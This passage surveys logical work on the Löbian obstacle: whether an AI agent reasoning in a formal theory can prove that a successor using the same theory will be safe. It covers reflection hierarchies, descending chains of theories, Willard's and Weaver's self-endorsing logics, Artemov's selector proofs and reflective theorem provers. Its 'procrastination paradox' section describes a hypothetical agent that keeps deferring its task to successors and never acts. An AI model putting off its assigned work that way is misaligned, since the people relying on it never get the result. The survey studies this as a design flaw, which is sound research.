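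Cezary Cieśliński uses a predicate for believable statements. Theorems of T are believable, and so is anything that follows from believable statements by modus ponens. If φ(n) is believable for every n, then "for every n, φ(n)" is believable too. Each extra axiom of U is a theorem of T and therefore believable, so uniform reflection is believable too. This is close to the coherent quantified belief that was the goal of the 2013 draft, except that the general statement is believable instead of proved. Löb's theorem does not make the system inconsistent, because the system has no rule for inferring φ from "φ is believable". A person still has to decide to believe the statements that the system proves believable. In *Reflecting on believability* (2024), Głowacki and Łełyk study this approach and consider how to justify the step from a theory to its soundness a fundamental problem in the epistemology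 of mathematics.

Leon Horsten argues in *On Reflection* (2021) that we can be warranted in believing that a theory is consistent without proving it. In his view, the project of reasoning in a theory presupposes that the theory is consistent, and engaging in the project entitles us to what it presupposes. He does not claim that the same process leads to uniform reflection. Brauer notes that philosophers generally regard entitlement as weaker than justification, and Halbach would not accept Horsten's reasoning in place of a soundness proof in a logic exam.

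Even a soundness proof might not provide new justification for believing that a theory T is sound. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, explains that this depends on a dispute familiar from the philosophy of perception. Conservatives hold that one can have justification for a belief only if one already has justification for certain background assumptions it rests on. If the soundness of T is such an assumption, one needs justification for it before one can have justification for the axioms, so an argument from the axioms to soundness cannot supply it. Liberals deny that one needs this prior justification, so on their view the argument can justify believing that T is sound.

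Philosophers still disagree about the thesis. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) uses it, along with Horsten's account, to support adding Con(PA) to PA. Halbach, however, suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". In his view, we quickly adopt a theory of truth for any system we accept, use that theory to construct an informal proof that the system is sound, and then forget that we added anything.

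Halbach also gives an example in which the supposed commitments lead to a contradiction. It starts from PA with a truth predicate that obeys the usual laws for "not", "and" and "every", even for sentences that contain the predicate. This theory proves no new sentences of arithmetic and looks reasonable. Each further stage adds the axiom that everything provable at the previous stage is true. The arithmetical sentences that all the finite stages together prove are still true, but adding the same axiom for the union of these stages produces a contradiction. So if accepting a theory committed us to every stage, accepting this one would commit us to a contradiction.

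Halbach does not consider the example decisive, because one could reply that the starting theory was unreasonable. The example is also not a problem for the hierarchy in the 2013 draft, whose stages are all sound if PA is. But it shows that a reasoner cannot safely keep asserting the soundness of whatever it currently accepts just because the starting point looked harmless.

### Belief or permission

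An agent that acts only on its own proofs needs a rule that permits it to act once it has a proof, but it doesn't need to believe that T is sound. Castaldo and Głowacki, in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* (2024), distinguish a similar attitude, accepting a theory as an instrument, from accepting it as a foundation. Brauer makes a related point about practical reliance. Relying on T seems to presuppose that it is consistent, since it makes no sense to rely on a theory that proves everything. Yet this is slightly too strong, because a theory's shortest contradiction might be too long for anyone to find, and reasoning in that theory could still be reliable. The designers have good reason to care whether T is reliable in this sense, but the agent can follow its rule without a view on whether it is.

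To approve a successor, the parent needs the soundness of the theory T as a premise. A rule that permits it to accept proofs in T one at a time cannot serve as that premise.

If the designers decide that the agent is entitled to the premise, they can let it use uniform reflection for T whenever it evaluates a successor. As in the 2013 draft's hierarchy, the agent can then approve a successor that reasons only in T, but not one with the same design as itself. Cieśliński's predicate leads to the same difficulty if the agent may act on whatever is believable, because the agent must then show that what its successor finds believable is true.

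The designers cannot avoid this by putting everything they are certain of into T at the start. Brauer shows that if the thesis holds for certainty, there is no computer-checkable list of axioms that we can be certain yields exactly the mathematics we are certain of. If there were, we would also be certain that the axioms are consistent, which they do not prove.

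## Chains of successors that do not run out of trust

In the 2013 draft's hierarchy, trust runs out after finitely many handovers because the designers build up from a bottom theory by adding soundness axioms. Several people working with MIRI tried to avoid this by defining an endless chain of theories, each proving the next one sound.

Such a chain cannot go in a circle. Suppose agents alternate between theories S and T, where S proves Con(T) and T proves Con(S). Then S proves that if S were inconsistent, T would prove that S is inconsistent by checking the contradiction. T also proves Con(S), so T would be inconsistent too. But S proves that T is consistent, so S proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem S is inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, point out that longer circles fail in the same way. An endless chain therefore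 needs infinitely many different theories.

### The naive chain

Number the theories in the order in which the agents use them, so that a parent reasons in Tₙ and its successor in Tₙ₊₁. The numbers now go up from parent to successor, the reverse of the earlier numbering. In the naive chain, Tₙ is PA plus uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁:

for every number x, □ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)

Here □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁. The definition is circular because it defines each theory in terms of the next and never defines one outright. The circularity alone is not a problem, because exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents Will Sawin's proof of this, from a MIRI workshop in December 2013.

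But all the theories in that sequence are inconsistent. To show this, we need only the fact that each theory proves the next one consistent, which PA can prove about the whole chain at once. Let C be the sentence "some theory in the chain is consistent", and let U be PA plus C. We can reason in U as follows:

1. By C, there is a number k for which Tₖ is consistent.
2. Tₖ proves Con(Tₖ₊₁), so Tₖ proves C.
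3. Tₖ also contains PA, so it proves everything that U proves.
4. Since Tₖ is consistent, U is consistent.

So U proves its own consistency, which means U is inconsistent and PA refutes C. But T₀ contains PA and proves Con(T₁), which implies C. T₀ is therefore inconsistent, and so is every other theory in the chain, by the same argument.

Step 2 shifts the index from k to k+1, but C mentions no particular index, so the shift leaves C unchanged. Giving the theories different numbers was meant to prevent any of them from asserting its own trustworthiness, but this fails when a sentence quantifies over the numbers.

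*Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers a similar chain of truth predicates, in which each predicate applies to sentences that contain the later ones. With these predicates, each theory can prove that the next one is sound, which recreates the naive chain and its inconsistency. The post compares the idea to Yablo's paradox, an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue.

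### Herreshoff's condition

The argument against the naive chain needs PA to prove, for all n at once, that Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). Herreshoff found a way to keep each separate instance of this fact while putting the general statement out of PA's reach. In Herreshoff's chain, Tₙ contains uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁ only under a condition:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every number x, □ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)

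PA can verify the condition for any particular n by calculation. If ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every n, so each Tₙ proves uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁ unconditionally. But PA does not prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent.

The proof that these theories are consistent begins with an argument in ZF. This argument supposes that ZF is inconsistent, so there is a smallest number n that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. The condition fails at n, so Tₙ has the same theorems as PA. Tₙ₋₁ is then PA plus uniform reflection for PA, and each earlier theory adds reflection once more, so T₀ adds it n times. ZF proves that every theory in this familiar finite hierarchy is consistent. ZF therefore proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, ZF proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent.

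An argument made outside ZF shows that T₀ is consistent if ZF is. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove that it is, and from that prove ZF's own consistency, so ZF would be inconsistent too. The consistency of the later theories follows one theory at a time. T₀ proves Con(T₁), so if T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove both that T₁ is consistent and that it is not.

Unfortunately, every theory in the chain also proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let Vₙ be Tₙ with Con(ZF) added as an axiom. The condition then holds for every n, so Vₙ proves uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁, and PA proves this for all n at once. One instance of reflection is "if Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent". Since Con(ZF) is an axiom of Vₙ, Vₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ does not prove ZF inconsistent, which means that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent. So PA proves that each theory in the chain V₀, V₁, V₂, … proves the next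 one consistent. By the argument against the naive chain, all of these theories are inconsistent. Since adding Con(ZF) to Tₙ produces a contradiction, Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

An agent in this chain can approve successors forever. It is also certain that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, even though it can show that any particular number does not.

### The procrastination paradox

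A false belief about set theory can affect an agent's practical decisions, as an example from Fallenstein and Soares shows. An agent wants a certain button to be pressed and does not care when. At each time step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases, so it can wait. Because it reasons this way at every step, it never presses the button.

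Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The suspicious step is the inference from "I will have a proof that the button will be pressed" to "the button will be pressed", which relies on the soundness of the later agent's theory. In their suggester–verifier model, the fallback action, pressing the button, has utility 1, and waiting has whatever utility the same agent achieves at the next step. If the agent's theory contained its own soundness schema, it would prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing.

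An agent that reasons in ZFC does not have the schema, so it cannot justify waiting and uses its fallback, which is to press the button. The Löbian obstacle that stops this agent from approving good successors also stops it from procrastinating. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They add that the paradox affects at least one system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

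Herreshoff's chain brings back the procrastination paradox. If the agent at step n reasons in Tₙ, it has uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁, so it can justify waiting, and so can every later agent. What the theories prove about the button is false, but this does not make them inconsistent. Each Tₙ proves that some later number codes a contradiction in ZF, and that the agent with that number will reason in plain PA, be unable to trust its successor, and press the button. If ZF is consistent, there is no such agent.

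### An unknown number of steps

Fallenstein proposed another approach, which needs only one theory. Add a constant κ to the language of PA, as the name of some number, without any axiom that says which. Let P be the theory that contains PA and, for each formula φ(κ), the axiom

if κ > 0 and □φ(κ), then φ(κ−1)

Here □ stands for provability in P itself. We can infer from the axioms that whatever P proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

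P is consistent, because its theorems are true whichever number κ names. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so all the theorems are true. If κ is 1, the axioms state that P's theorems are true when κ is 0, as just shown. The case of 2 follows from the case of 1, and so on. P is also compatible with Löb's theorem. When φ is 0=1, the axiom gives "if κ > 0, then P is consistent", but P does not prove that κ > 0, since its theorems must also be true when κ is 0.

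Suppose an agent acts only if P proves that the act keeps the world safe for κ steps, and it is considering spending one step to build a successor with the same rule and theory. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the agent knows that its successor will act only on a proof that the act is safe for κ steps from the successor's start. By the axiom, the act is then safe for κ−1 steps. If the building step is also safe, the total is κ steps from the parent's start, as the parent's rule requires. The parent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on without end or any loss of mathematical strength.

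Someone outside the system who knows that P's theorems hold for every value of κ can conclude that these agents are safe for any number of steps. The agents themselves can prove safety only for κ steps, so the design suits only goals that one can restate with a time limit. The design does avoid procrastination. An agent that wants the button pressed would have to justify waiting even in the case where κ is 0, and in that case no axiom lets it trust its successor, so it presses the button.

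### A chain of sound theories

After the December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, described a chain that Fallenstein had worked out with Paul Christiano. It keeps Herreshoff's condition but asserts much less about the next theory. Tₙ is PA plus a single axiom:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Con(Tₙ₊₁)

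The same detour, this time through ZFC, shows that all these theories are consistent. They are therefore also sound, because the only axiom of Tₙ outside PA is a conditional whose conclusion, that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, is true. Changing the condition to "n does not code a contradiction in T₀" removes the need for ZFC. The proof then needs only the assumption that adding consistency statements to PA any finite number of times does not produce a contradiction.

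An agent that knows only that its successor's theory is consistent can still trust some of what the successor proves. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved a false Π₁ sentence, one of the form "every number passes this test". Some number would fail the test, PA would prove this by calculation, and Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. So Tₙ proves that every Π₁ sentence provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true. This argument does not cover "ZF is inconsistent", which states that a certain number exists. The derivation that made Herreshoff's theories unsound needed reflection for that sentence.

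The agents can therefore approve successors indefinitely if "act b leads to G" is a Π₁ sentence. Fallenstein gives the example of avoiding the destruction of the world. If the world is computable, a finite calculation can determine whether it has been destroyed by time t, so the goal is met exactly when the answer is no for every t.

Fallenstein and Soares extend this to agents that maximize a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less. The claim that act a is at least as good as act b compares two infinite sums. It holds exactly when, for every pair of cut-off times, what a has earned by the first, plus the most it could still earn afterward, is at least what b has earned by the second. If the rewards, the discount factors and the sum of all the discount factors are computable rational numbers, checking each pair takes only a finite calculation, so the comparison is a Π₁ sentence.

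"The button will eventually be pressed" is not a Π₁ sentence, so an agent in this chain cannot rely on its successor's proof of it and has to press the button itself.

Each agent can still prove slightly less than its parent, since Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves and also Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ does not prove. Fallenstein argued that these losses are limited because the ordinals measuring the theories' strength never rise along the chain and cannot fall forever, so from some point on they are all equal. Fallenstein conjectured that they equal PA's ordinal from the start, but had not had time to check. This is correct by the measure based on Π₂ sentences, since each Tₙ only adds a true Π₁ sentence to PA. So even the first agent in this chain cannot prove the general theorem about the hydra game, whereas in the finite hierarchy only the agents near the bottom cannot prove it.

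### Coherent quantified belief

None of these constructions meets the 2013 draft's requirement of coherent quantified belief, which would let an agent infer "for every n, φ(n)" from "for every n, I can prove φ(n)". Weaver showed in December 2013, with the example about codes of proofs of 0=1, that no consistent theory containing PA can meet this requirement.

The desideratum of coherent quantified belief is as strong as uniform reflection, even though it concerns only statements whose every instance is provably provable. One such statement is "if p codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". T proves that every instance is provable, by the same kind of argument by cases that Łełyk and Nicolai use in their theory of implicit commitment. Coherent quantified belief would therefore give T the general statement, which is uniform reflection for T.

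The 2013 draft nevertheless claims to have met this desideratum. Herreshoff's chain does have a similar property, that if Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x) for every x, then Tₙ proves φ(x) for every x. But this involves two theories, while the desideratum as Weaver states it involves only one. An agent in the chain can generalize from what its successor can prove but not from what it can prove itself. It could get some of the benefit by doing its routine work in its successor's theory, whose results it can trust without rechecking them.

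### What logicians knew about descending chains

The logician Haim Gaifman once asked whether a computer could list an endless sequence of consistent theories, each proving the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently answered the question. Their theorem, as Łełyk and Walsh state it, has two parts:

- There is a computable sequence of sound theories that extend PA in which each Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁).
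- There is no computably enumerable sequence of consistent theories that extend PA for which PA proves "for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)".

The second part rules out the naive chain. Fallenstein's chain is an example of the first part, and the second part does not rule it out because PA can prove each link but not the general statement that all the links hold. Fallenstein argues in the note that if PA could prove the general statement, T₀ would be inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh find the theorem in, among other places, a book that Smoryński published in 1985, so the existence of a chain like Fallenstein's was already known.

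Albert Visser constructed a predecessor of Herreshoff's chain in 1988. It is a computable sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves every instance of uniform reflection for the next. Łełyk and Walsh's proof of Visser's theorem uses the same condition about contradictions in ZF. Visser's theories are also unsound, because they prove false sentences of the form "some number passes this test".

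One might hope for a cleverer condition that would give full uniform reflection and soundness together. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh ruled this out in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*. Their results depend on how much each theory proves about the next:

| What each theory proves about the next | Can a computer list an endless chain of theories that all have this property? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes, but not if PA proves that the whole chain descends |
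| Its Π₂ theorems are true | Yes |
| Its Π₃ theorems are true | No |
| Its Π¹₁ theorems are true | No, and there is no uncomputable chain either |

Uniform reflection covers sentences of every arithmetical form, including Π₃. So if a computer can list a chain in which each theory proves uniform reflection for the next, none of the theories in it is sound. Replacing the condition about ZF in Herreshoff's chain with a different one would therefore not remove the fault.

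The proof for Π₃ sentences shifts the index again. Suppose such a chain exists. The statement that it descends has the form "for every n there is a proof", so it is a Π₂ sentence, and it is true by assumption. A theory whose Π₃ theorems are all true is consistent with every true Π₂ sentence, so we can add this one to T₀ without contradiction. T₀ also proves that the Π₃ theorems of T₁ are true, so the enlarged T₀ proves that such a chain exists, the one starting at T₁. PA plus the sentence "such a chain exists" therefore proves its own consistency, so PA refutes that sentence. The argument fails for Fallenstein's chain because a theory that is merely consistent may contradict a true Π₂ sentence.

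The Π₂ row seems to conflict with the procrastination paradox. If all of a theory's Π₂ theorems are true, so is any theorem that some number passes a test, and "the button will eventually be pressed" is a sentence of that form. Łełyk and Walsh's methods give a computable chain of sound theories in which each proves that the next one's Π₂ theorems are true. Every agent in that chain could apparently justify waiting, and sound theories would then prove a falsehood.

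The length of the proofs prevents this. In Łełyk and Walsh's construction, Tₙ justifies trust in the next theory only if certain sentences of the form "some number passes this test" are true, and the list grows with n. An agent using Tₙ can confirm each sentence by finding such a number, but the numbers can be enormous. If each agent has a time limit that its parent can verify, some agent will run out of time before it has justified waiting, and it will press the button. Without time limits, a parent would have to prove that its successor's search ever ends.

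Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem about Π₃ sentences concerns chains that a computer can list. Łełyk and Walsh show that more complicated chains exist for every higher level of soundness, provided that each theory may refer to the next by a description that no computer can evaluate. This is little help to a parent that has its successor's source code, because the parent would still have to prove that the theory in the code is the one described.

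Π¹₁ sentences begin with "for every set of numbers". Among theories that contain ACA₀ and whose Π¹₁ theorems are all true, every descent ends, as it does for ordinals. Pakhomov and Walsh therefore assign each such theory an ordinal, its reflection rank. For many theories, this rank equals the ordinal proof theorists already used to measure the theory's strength. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) takes this as a partial explanation of why the theories mathematicians actually use seem to line up in order of strength, with no endless descents among them. An agent that insisted on Π¹₁ soundness in its successors would again face a countdown, starting from the rank of its own theory.

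## Logics and theorem provers that vouch for their own proofs

The chains in the last section all use the standard formula for provability and theories that contain PA, and Löb's theorem needs both. A logic that violates one of the theorem's assumptions might prove its own reliability, so a parent and its successor could share one theory. Logicians have built several such logics. Software engineers have faced a related problem since the 1970s, when they first wanted theorem provers to accept new methods of proof.

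### Theories in which numbers may run out

Any theory can be extended with the axiom "there is no proof of 0=1 from the other axioms together with this one", which states that the extended theory is consistent. But if the original theory contains PA, the extended theory is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, because it proves its own consistency. The computer scientist Dan Willard looked for theories weak enough to remain consistent with this axiom added, and he describes several in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001).

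Willard's theories replace addition and multiplication with subtraction, division and other operations whose result is never larger than the largest input. One can still write "x plus y is z" as "z minus x is y", and so state that addition is commutative wherever sums exist. The theories prove all the Π₁ theorems of PA in translated form. But the theory ISREF does not prove that every number has a successor, let alone that every two numbers have a sum. It can prove particular cases, such as that 8 follows 7, because it has a name for each number.

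This is enough to block Löb's theorem, because the derivability conditions describe how to build longer proofs from shorter ones. Distribution, for instance, joins a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ. The combined proof has a larger code number, and ISREF cannot prove in general that this number exists.

ISREF has an axiom of self-trust for each sentence φ. Roughly, it states that if φ has a proof that mentions no number above i, then φ holds in the finite world that contains only the numbers up to i. Willard shows that these axioms are safe:

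1. Suppose some axiom of self-trust is false, and take the smallest i at which one fails. Then there is a proof that mentions no number above i, but its conclusion is false in the world of numbers up to i.
2. At least one axiom used in the proof must also be false in that world.
3. It is not an ordinary axiom. The ordinary axioms are true statements about all numbers, and their operations never lead to larger numbers, so they stay true if the numbers stop at i.
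4. It must therefore be an axiom of self-trust. But if one of those is false in the world up to i, it fails at some number smaller than i, which contradicts the choice of i.

Step 3 would break down if the theory had the axiom that every number has a successor, which is false in any finite world. Willard's theory, called IS, keeps addition and gives up only multiplication, but it proves its own consistency only in a weaker sense, namely that no semantic tableau proof leads to a contradiction. A tableau proof assumes that a sentence is false and breaks it into parts until every branch contains a contradiction, without using lemmas.

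Willard (2013) summarises the limits of such exceptions in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*. The negative results apply to natural theories that prove enough about arithmetic.

| What the theory proves about growth | Can it prove its own consistency? |
|---|---|
| Not even that every number has a successor | Yes, for ordinary proofs |
| Every number has a successor | Not for ordinary proofs |
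| Every two numbers have a sum | Yes, for tableau proofs |
| Every two numbers have a product | In most cases, not even for tableau proofs |

A theory with addition can go slightly further and allow lemmas in its tableau proofs if they have Π₁ or Σ₁ form. (A Σ₁ sentence states that some number passes a mechanical test.) If the lemmas may be one level more complex, Gödel's limit applies again.

Consistency is also a weaker property than soundness. Willard proves that even a theory without successor cannot have the soundness schema for every Π₁ sentence if it proves PA's Π₁ theorems. ISREF, however, proves the schema for Σ₁ sentences. For other sentences it proves an approximation: if φ is provable, then φ holds when "for every number" is restricted to numbers with at least two numbers above them. Willard offers this as a partial answer to how people find the motivation to think when they cannot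 assume that their own reasoning is consistent. They can at least assume that what they prove holds for numbers of reasonable size.

An agent might be able to use this if its goal had a deadline. "The world is intact until the year 3000" involves no unlimited search through the numbers, so ISREF proves that if this sentence is provable, it is true. The parent needs the same result about "act b keeps the world intact until 3000", for every b at once. Willard reports, without giving the proof, that a variant of ISREF proves such results for sentences with a variable. A parent and its successor could then reason in the same theory. But this theory would be very awkward for an agent that has to study programs. To prove that a calculation finishes, the agent would have to name numbers large enough to record the whole calculation, because the theory doesn't guarantee in general that such numbers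 exist.

### Assertible but not necessarily true

Weaver keeps all of PA and adds a second predicate alongside provability. Let ■φ mean that φ is assertible, in the sense that a perfect rational justification for φ exists. The justification need not be a proof in any particular formal system. The axioms are:

- "A and B" is assertible exactly when A and B both are, and "A or B" exactly when at least one of them is.
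- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n.
- If A(n) is assertible for some n, so is "there is an n such that A(n)".
- If A → B and A are both assertible, so is B.
- If A, then A is assertible. Weaver calls this capture.

The logic lacks the converse of capture, ■A → A. Under that principle, every justification would be valid, including those that use the principle itself, which Weaver regards as circular. The logic is also intuitionistic, so one may not assume "A or not A" for sentences that contain ■, though ordinary arithmetical sentences still obey classical logic.

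A sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows why both restrictions matter. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible, but by capture it is, a contradiction. So L is false, and the argument stops there unless we add one of two principles. If we had ■L → L, we could conclude that L is not assertible, which is what L states, so L would also be true. If we could assume that L either is or is not assertible, we could derive ■(0=1).

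Weaver builds a system that endorses itself, starting from a theory S that contains PA. The system S■ adds the axioms for ■, induction for sentences that contain ■, and an axiom stating that all of these axioms are assertible. In Theorem 3.1, Weaver shows that S■ proves both that every theorem of S■ is assertible and that the consistency of S■ is assertible. The proof follows the usual informal argument for soundness, with "assertible" in place of "true".

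Theorem 3.1 would mean little if S■ could prove any sentence assertible. The axioms alone don't rule this out, since they remain consistent if ■ holds of every sentence, including 0=1. Theorem 3.2 shows from outside S■ that if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S■ does not prove A, ■A, ■■A, or A with any longer string of ■s in front. The theorem needs S to be sound. If S is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, then S■ proves ■(0=1).

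Weaver gives agents a "box rule", under which ■A permits any act that A permits. An agent that has proved that A is provable can derive ■A and act, so it can use results from a notebook or another prover. It can also act on "for every n, φ(n) is provable", because it can derive ■φ(n) for every n, and from that ■(for every n, φ(n)). The stacked rule with □, □□ and so on could not do this. The box rule also avoids permitting too much, since it does not let an agent remove "PA proves" from both halves of a conditional. Like Cieśliński's believability predicate, ■ separates endorsement from proof, and the designers decide that endorsement is enough for action.

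To let an agent approve a successor, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms stating that each is one more than the next. The first agent may perform an act once it has proved that the act leads to G with κ₁ copies of ■ in front, the second needs κ₂ copies, and so on. The first agent knows that the second will act only after finding such a proof. By Theorem 3.1, whatever the second agent has proved is assertible, which puts one more ■ in front of G. This gives κ₂ + 1 copies, which equals κ₁, so the first agent may activate the second. The second may activate a third in the same way, and all of them reason in the same theory.

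These constants cannot all have ordinary numbers as values, because the values would have to decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent, since any proof uses only finitely many of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He admits that the formalism is nonstandard and assumes without proof that both theorems also hold in it.

The larger problem is that this derivation doesn't require any agent to do the task itself. Each agent may leave it to the next, which brings back the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein's design with a single κ avoids the paradox because an agent must allow for the case where κ is 0, but Weaver's constants exclude that case.

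### Proofs one can point to

Weaver's theorem-proving machine could use its assistant's result once it had the assistant's proof. Artemov (1999), in *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification*, builds on this difference between having a proof and knowing that one exists. Write t:φ for "t codes a proof of φ in T". For any particular t and φ, T proves

t:φ → φ

T can prove this by checking t and arguing by cases, as Łełyk and Nicolai do. Artemov calls the principle explicit reflection. It does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because □φ means only that some suitable t exists.

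Explicit reflection adds no mathematical strength, but it requires a specific t. A parent can't supply t for its successor's proofs because the successor hasn't found them yet. If the parent tries to cover all of them with "for every t and every x, if t codes a proof of φ(x), then φ(x)", it needs uniform reflection again.

More recently, Artemov has used explicit proofs to argue that PA does prove its own consistency after all. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, treats consistency as an infinite series of statements, "0 does not code a proof of 0=1", "1 does not code a proof of 0=1" and so on. A selector proof of a series has two parts: a procedure s that computes a proof of the nth statement from n, and a single proof that s always works. For the consistency of PA, the procedure takes a derivation D and does the following:

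1. Find the complexity of the most complex formula in D.
2. Write down a formula that defines truth for sentences up to that complexity.
3. Prove that every line of D is true in this sense.
4. Prove that 0=1 is not, and conclude that D does not end in 0=1.

PA can verify that this procedure works for every D, so it proves "for every x, s(x) codes a proof that x does not code a proof of 0=1". This sentence is not Con(PA), so Gödel's theorem does not rule out PA proving it.

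The same method works for the union of PA, PA + Con(PA) and all later finite stages. Any derivation in the union belongs to some stage n, and the consistency of stage n is an axiom of the union. Similarly, an agent that reasons in T+ω can approve a successor that reasons in T+n only after choosing n.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, concludes that the supposed unprovability of consistency is no barrier to self-verifying AI. But an agent reasoning in PA already had essentially this result, because Weaver's argument by cases also provides a selector. If x did code a contradiction, that selector would derive the required statement from it. Artemov calls such a selector "gerrymandered" and excludes it by requiring a genuine argument that no derivation ends in a contradiction. That is a reasonable condition on consistency proofs, but it concerns the informal argument behind the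 selector, and formally PA proves the same kind of statement about both selectors.

A parent needs to prove that its successor will never find a contradiction. The selector lets it check any derivation it is given, but does not let it prove that general statement. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends Artemov's result to ZF and many stronger theories, and states that selector proofs do not yield □A → A.

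Artemov cites a lemma, due to Gadsby, that PA would prove the general statement if all the proofs a selector produces used axioms from one finite part of PA. The consistency proof doesn't meet this condition, because more complex derivations need more axioms, without limit. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that PA can give selector proofs of consistency for some theories slightly stronger than itself. PA + Con(PA) is not one of them, as Taishi Kurahashi and Sinclaire noted independently.

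### Giving up introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* drops internal necessitation, one of the derivability conditions. In a logic of belief, this condition becomes positive introspection, the axiom that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. The paper's two logics omit this axiom for both knowledge and belief. They keep the axioms that an agent knows only truths, believes whatever it knows and does not believe contradictions. To stop belief from becoming too loose, one logic adds the axiom that an agent believes φ only if its beliefs do not rule out that it knows φ. The other requires only that the agent's knowledge does not rule this out.

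Löb's theorem is not derivable in either logic. But according to the paper, a realistic agent can also reason about self-referential sentences. One such sentence, D, is equivalent to "the agent does not know D", and it refutes the part of each logic that deals with knowledge.

1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, because knowledge is always true.
2. If D is true, the agent does not know D. So the agent does not know D.
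3. That is what D states, so the logic proves D.
4. Both logics include the rule that the agent knows every theorem, so the agent knows D, which contradicts step 2.

This argument is a version of the knower paradox, and it does not use introspection. It doesn't apply to belief alone, since beliefs may be false. An agent that used only the belief half could hold that a successor of the same kind will not believe a contradiction, but not that the successor's beliefs are true, which step 3 of the parent's argument requires. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA also cannot give up introspection, because PA proves internal necessitation.

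### Provers that accept new rules

Engineers use theorem provers to check the designs of chips and programs, and an error in the prover could hide a fault. The safest prover has a few simple rules, but its proofs are long, so users want to add shortcuts. Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz discussed how to add them in 1979. According to Artemov, they required a prover to be sound, extensible and stable. Extensible means that users can add a rule after verifying it, and Artemov takes stable to mean that the added rules never let the prover prove anything it could not prove before.

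Suppose a prover V has proved □A → □B, meaning that if A has a proof, so does B. V could then add the rule "from A, infer B". Artemov proves that all such additions are harmless exactly when V never proves □φ without also proving φ. A consistent prover that falsely proves its own inconsistency fails this condition.

A sound prover passes the stability test but cannot prove that it does. To do so, it would have to prove □□φ → □φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, proving this when φ is 0=1 would yield a proof of □(0=1), so the prover would prove its own inconsistency. One can add stability as an axiom, but the enlarged prover then needs another axiom of the same kind. Repeating this step produces what Artemov calls a "reflection tower". The natural theory for justifying the whole tower contains every true Π₁ sentence, and no computer can list its axioms.

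Artemov's remedy is to verify rules explicitly. To add a rule that infers B from A, the user supplies a program f, and V proves that f turns any proof of A into a proof of B. V can then prove that the rule adds no new theorems, because f can remove every use of it. This takes more work from the user but doesn't require V to assume its own soundness.

Robert Boyer and J Moore had put another solution into practice in 1981. Users of their prover could write a simplification procedure, called a metafunction, as a program in the prover's own logic. Once the prover had proved that the simplified expression always has the same value as the original, it could run the program directly instead of deriving each simplification step by step. This correctness theorem is about the values of expressions, not provability, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The method is limited to expressions whose values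 the logic can define.

Intel's Forte verification system uses a language called reFLect, which lets users prove a statement by running it as a program and checking that the result is "true". *On the Semantics of ReFLect* (2013) points out that this method is sound only if the language has the right formal semantics. The justification comes from people who study the language from outside.

In his 1995 survey, *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, John Harrison questioned whether provers needed reflection. In the main alternative, which goes back to a prover called LCF, only a small kernel can create theorems. Users can write any shortcut they like, but it must produce its result through the kernel's basic steps. Harrison argued that nobody had shown that this approach was too slow, or that reflection was much use in practice. He also distinguished principles that strengthen a logic,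 such as the soundness schema, from those that only shorten proofs.

Jared Davis's Milawa is probably the prover most like a self-modifying agent. It starts with a simple proof checker and replaces it with a series of more powerful ones. Before each replacement, the current checker must verify a proof that everything the new checker accepts is also provable under the original rules.

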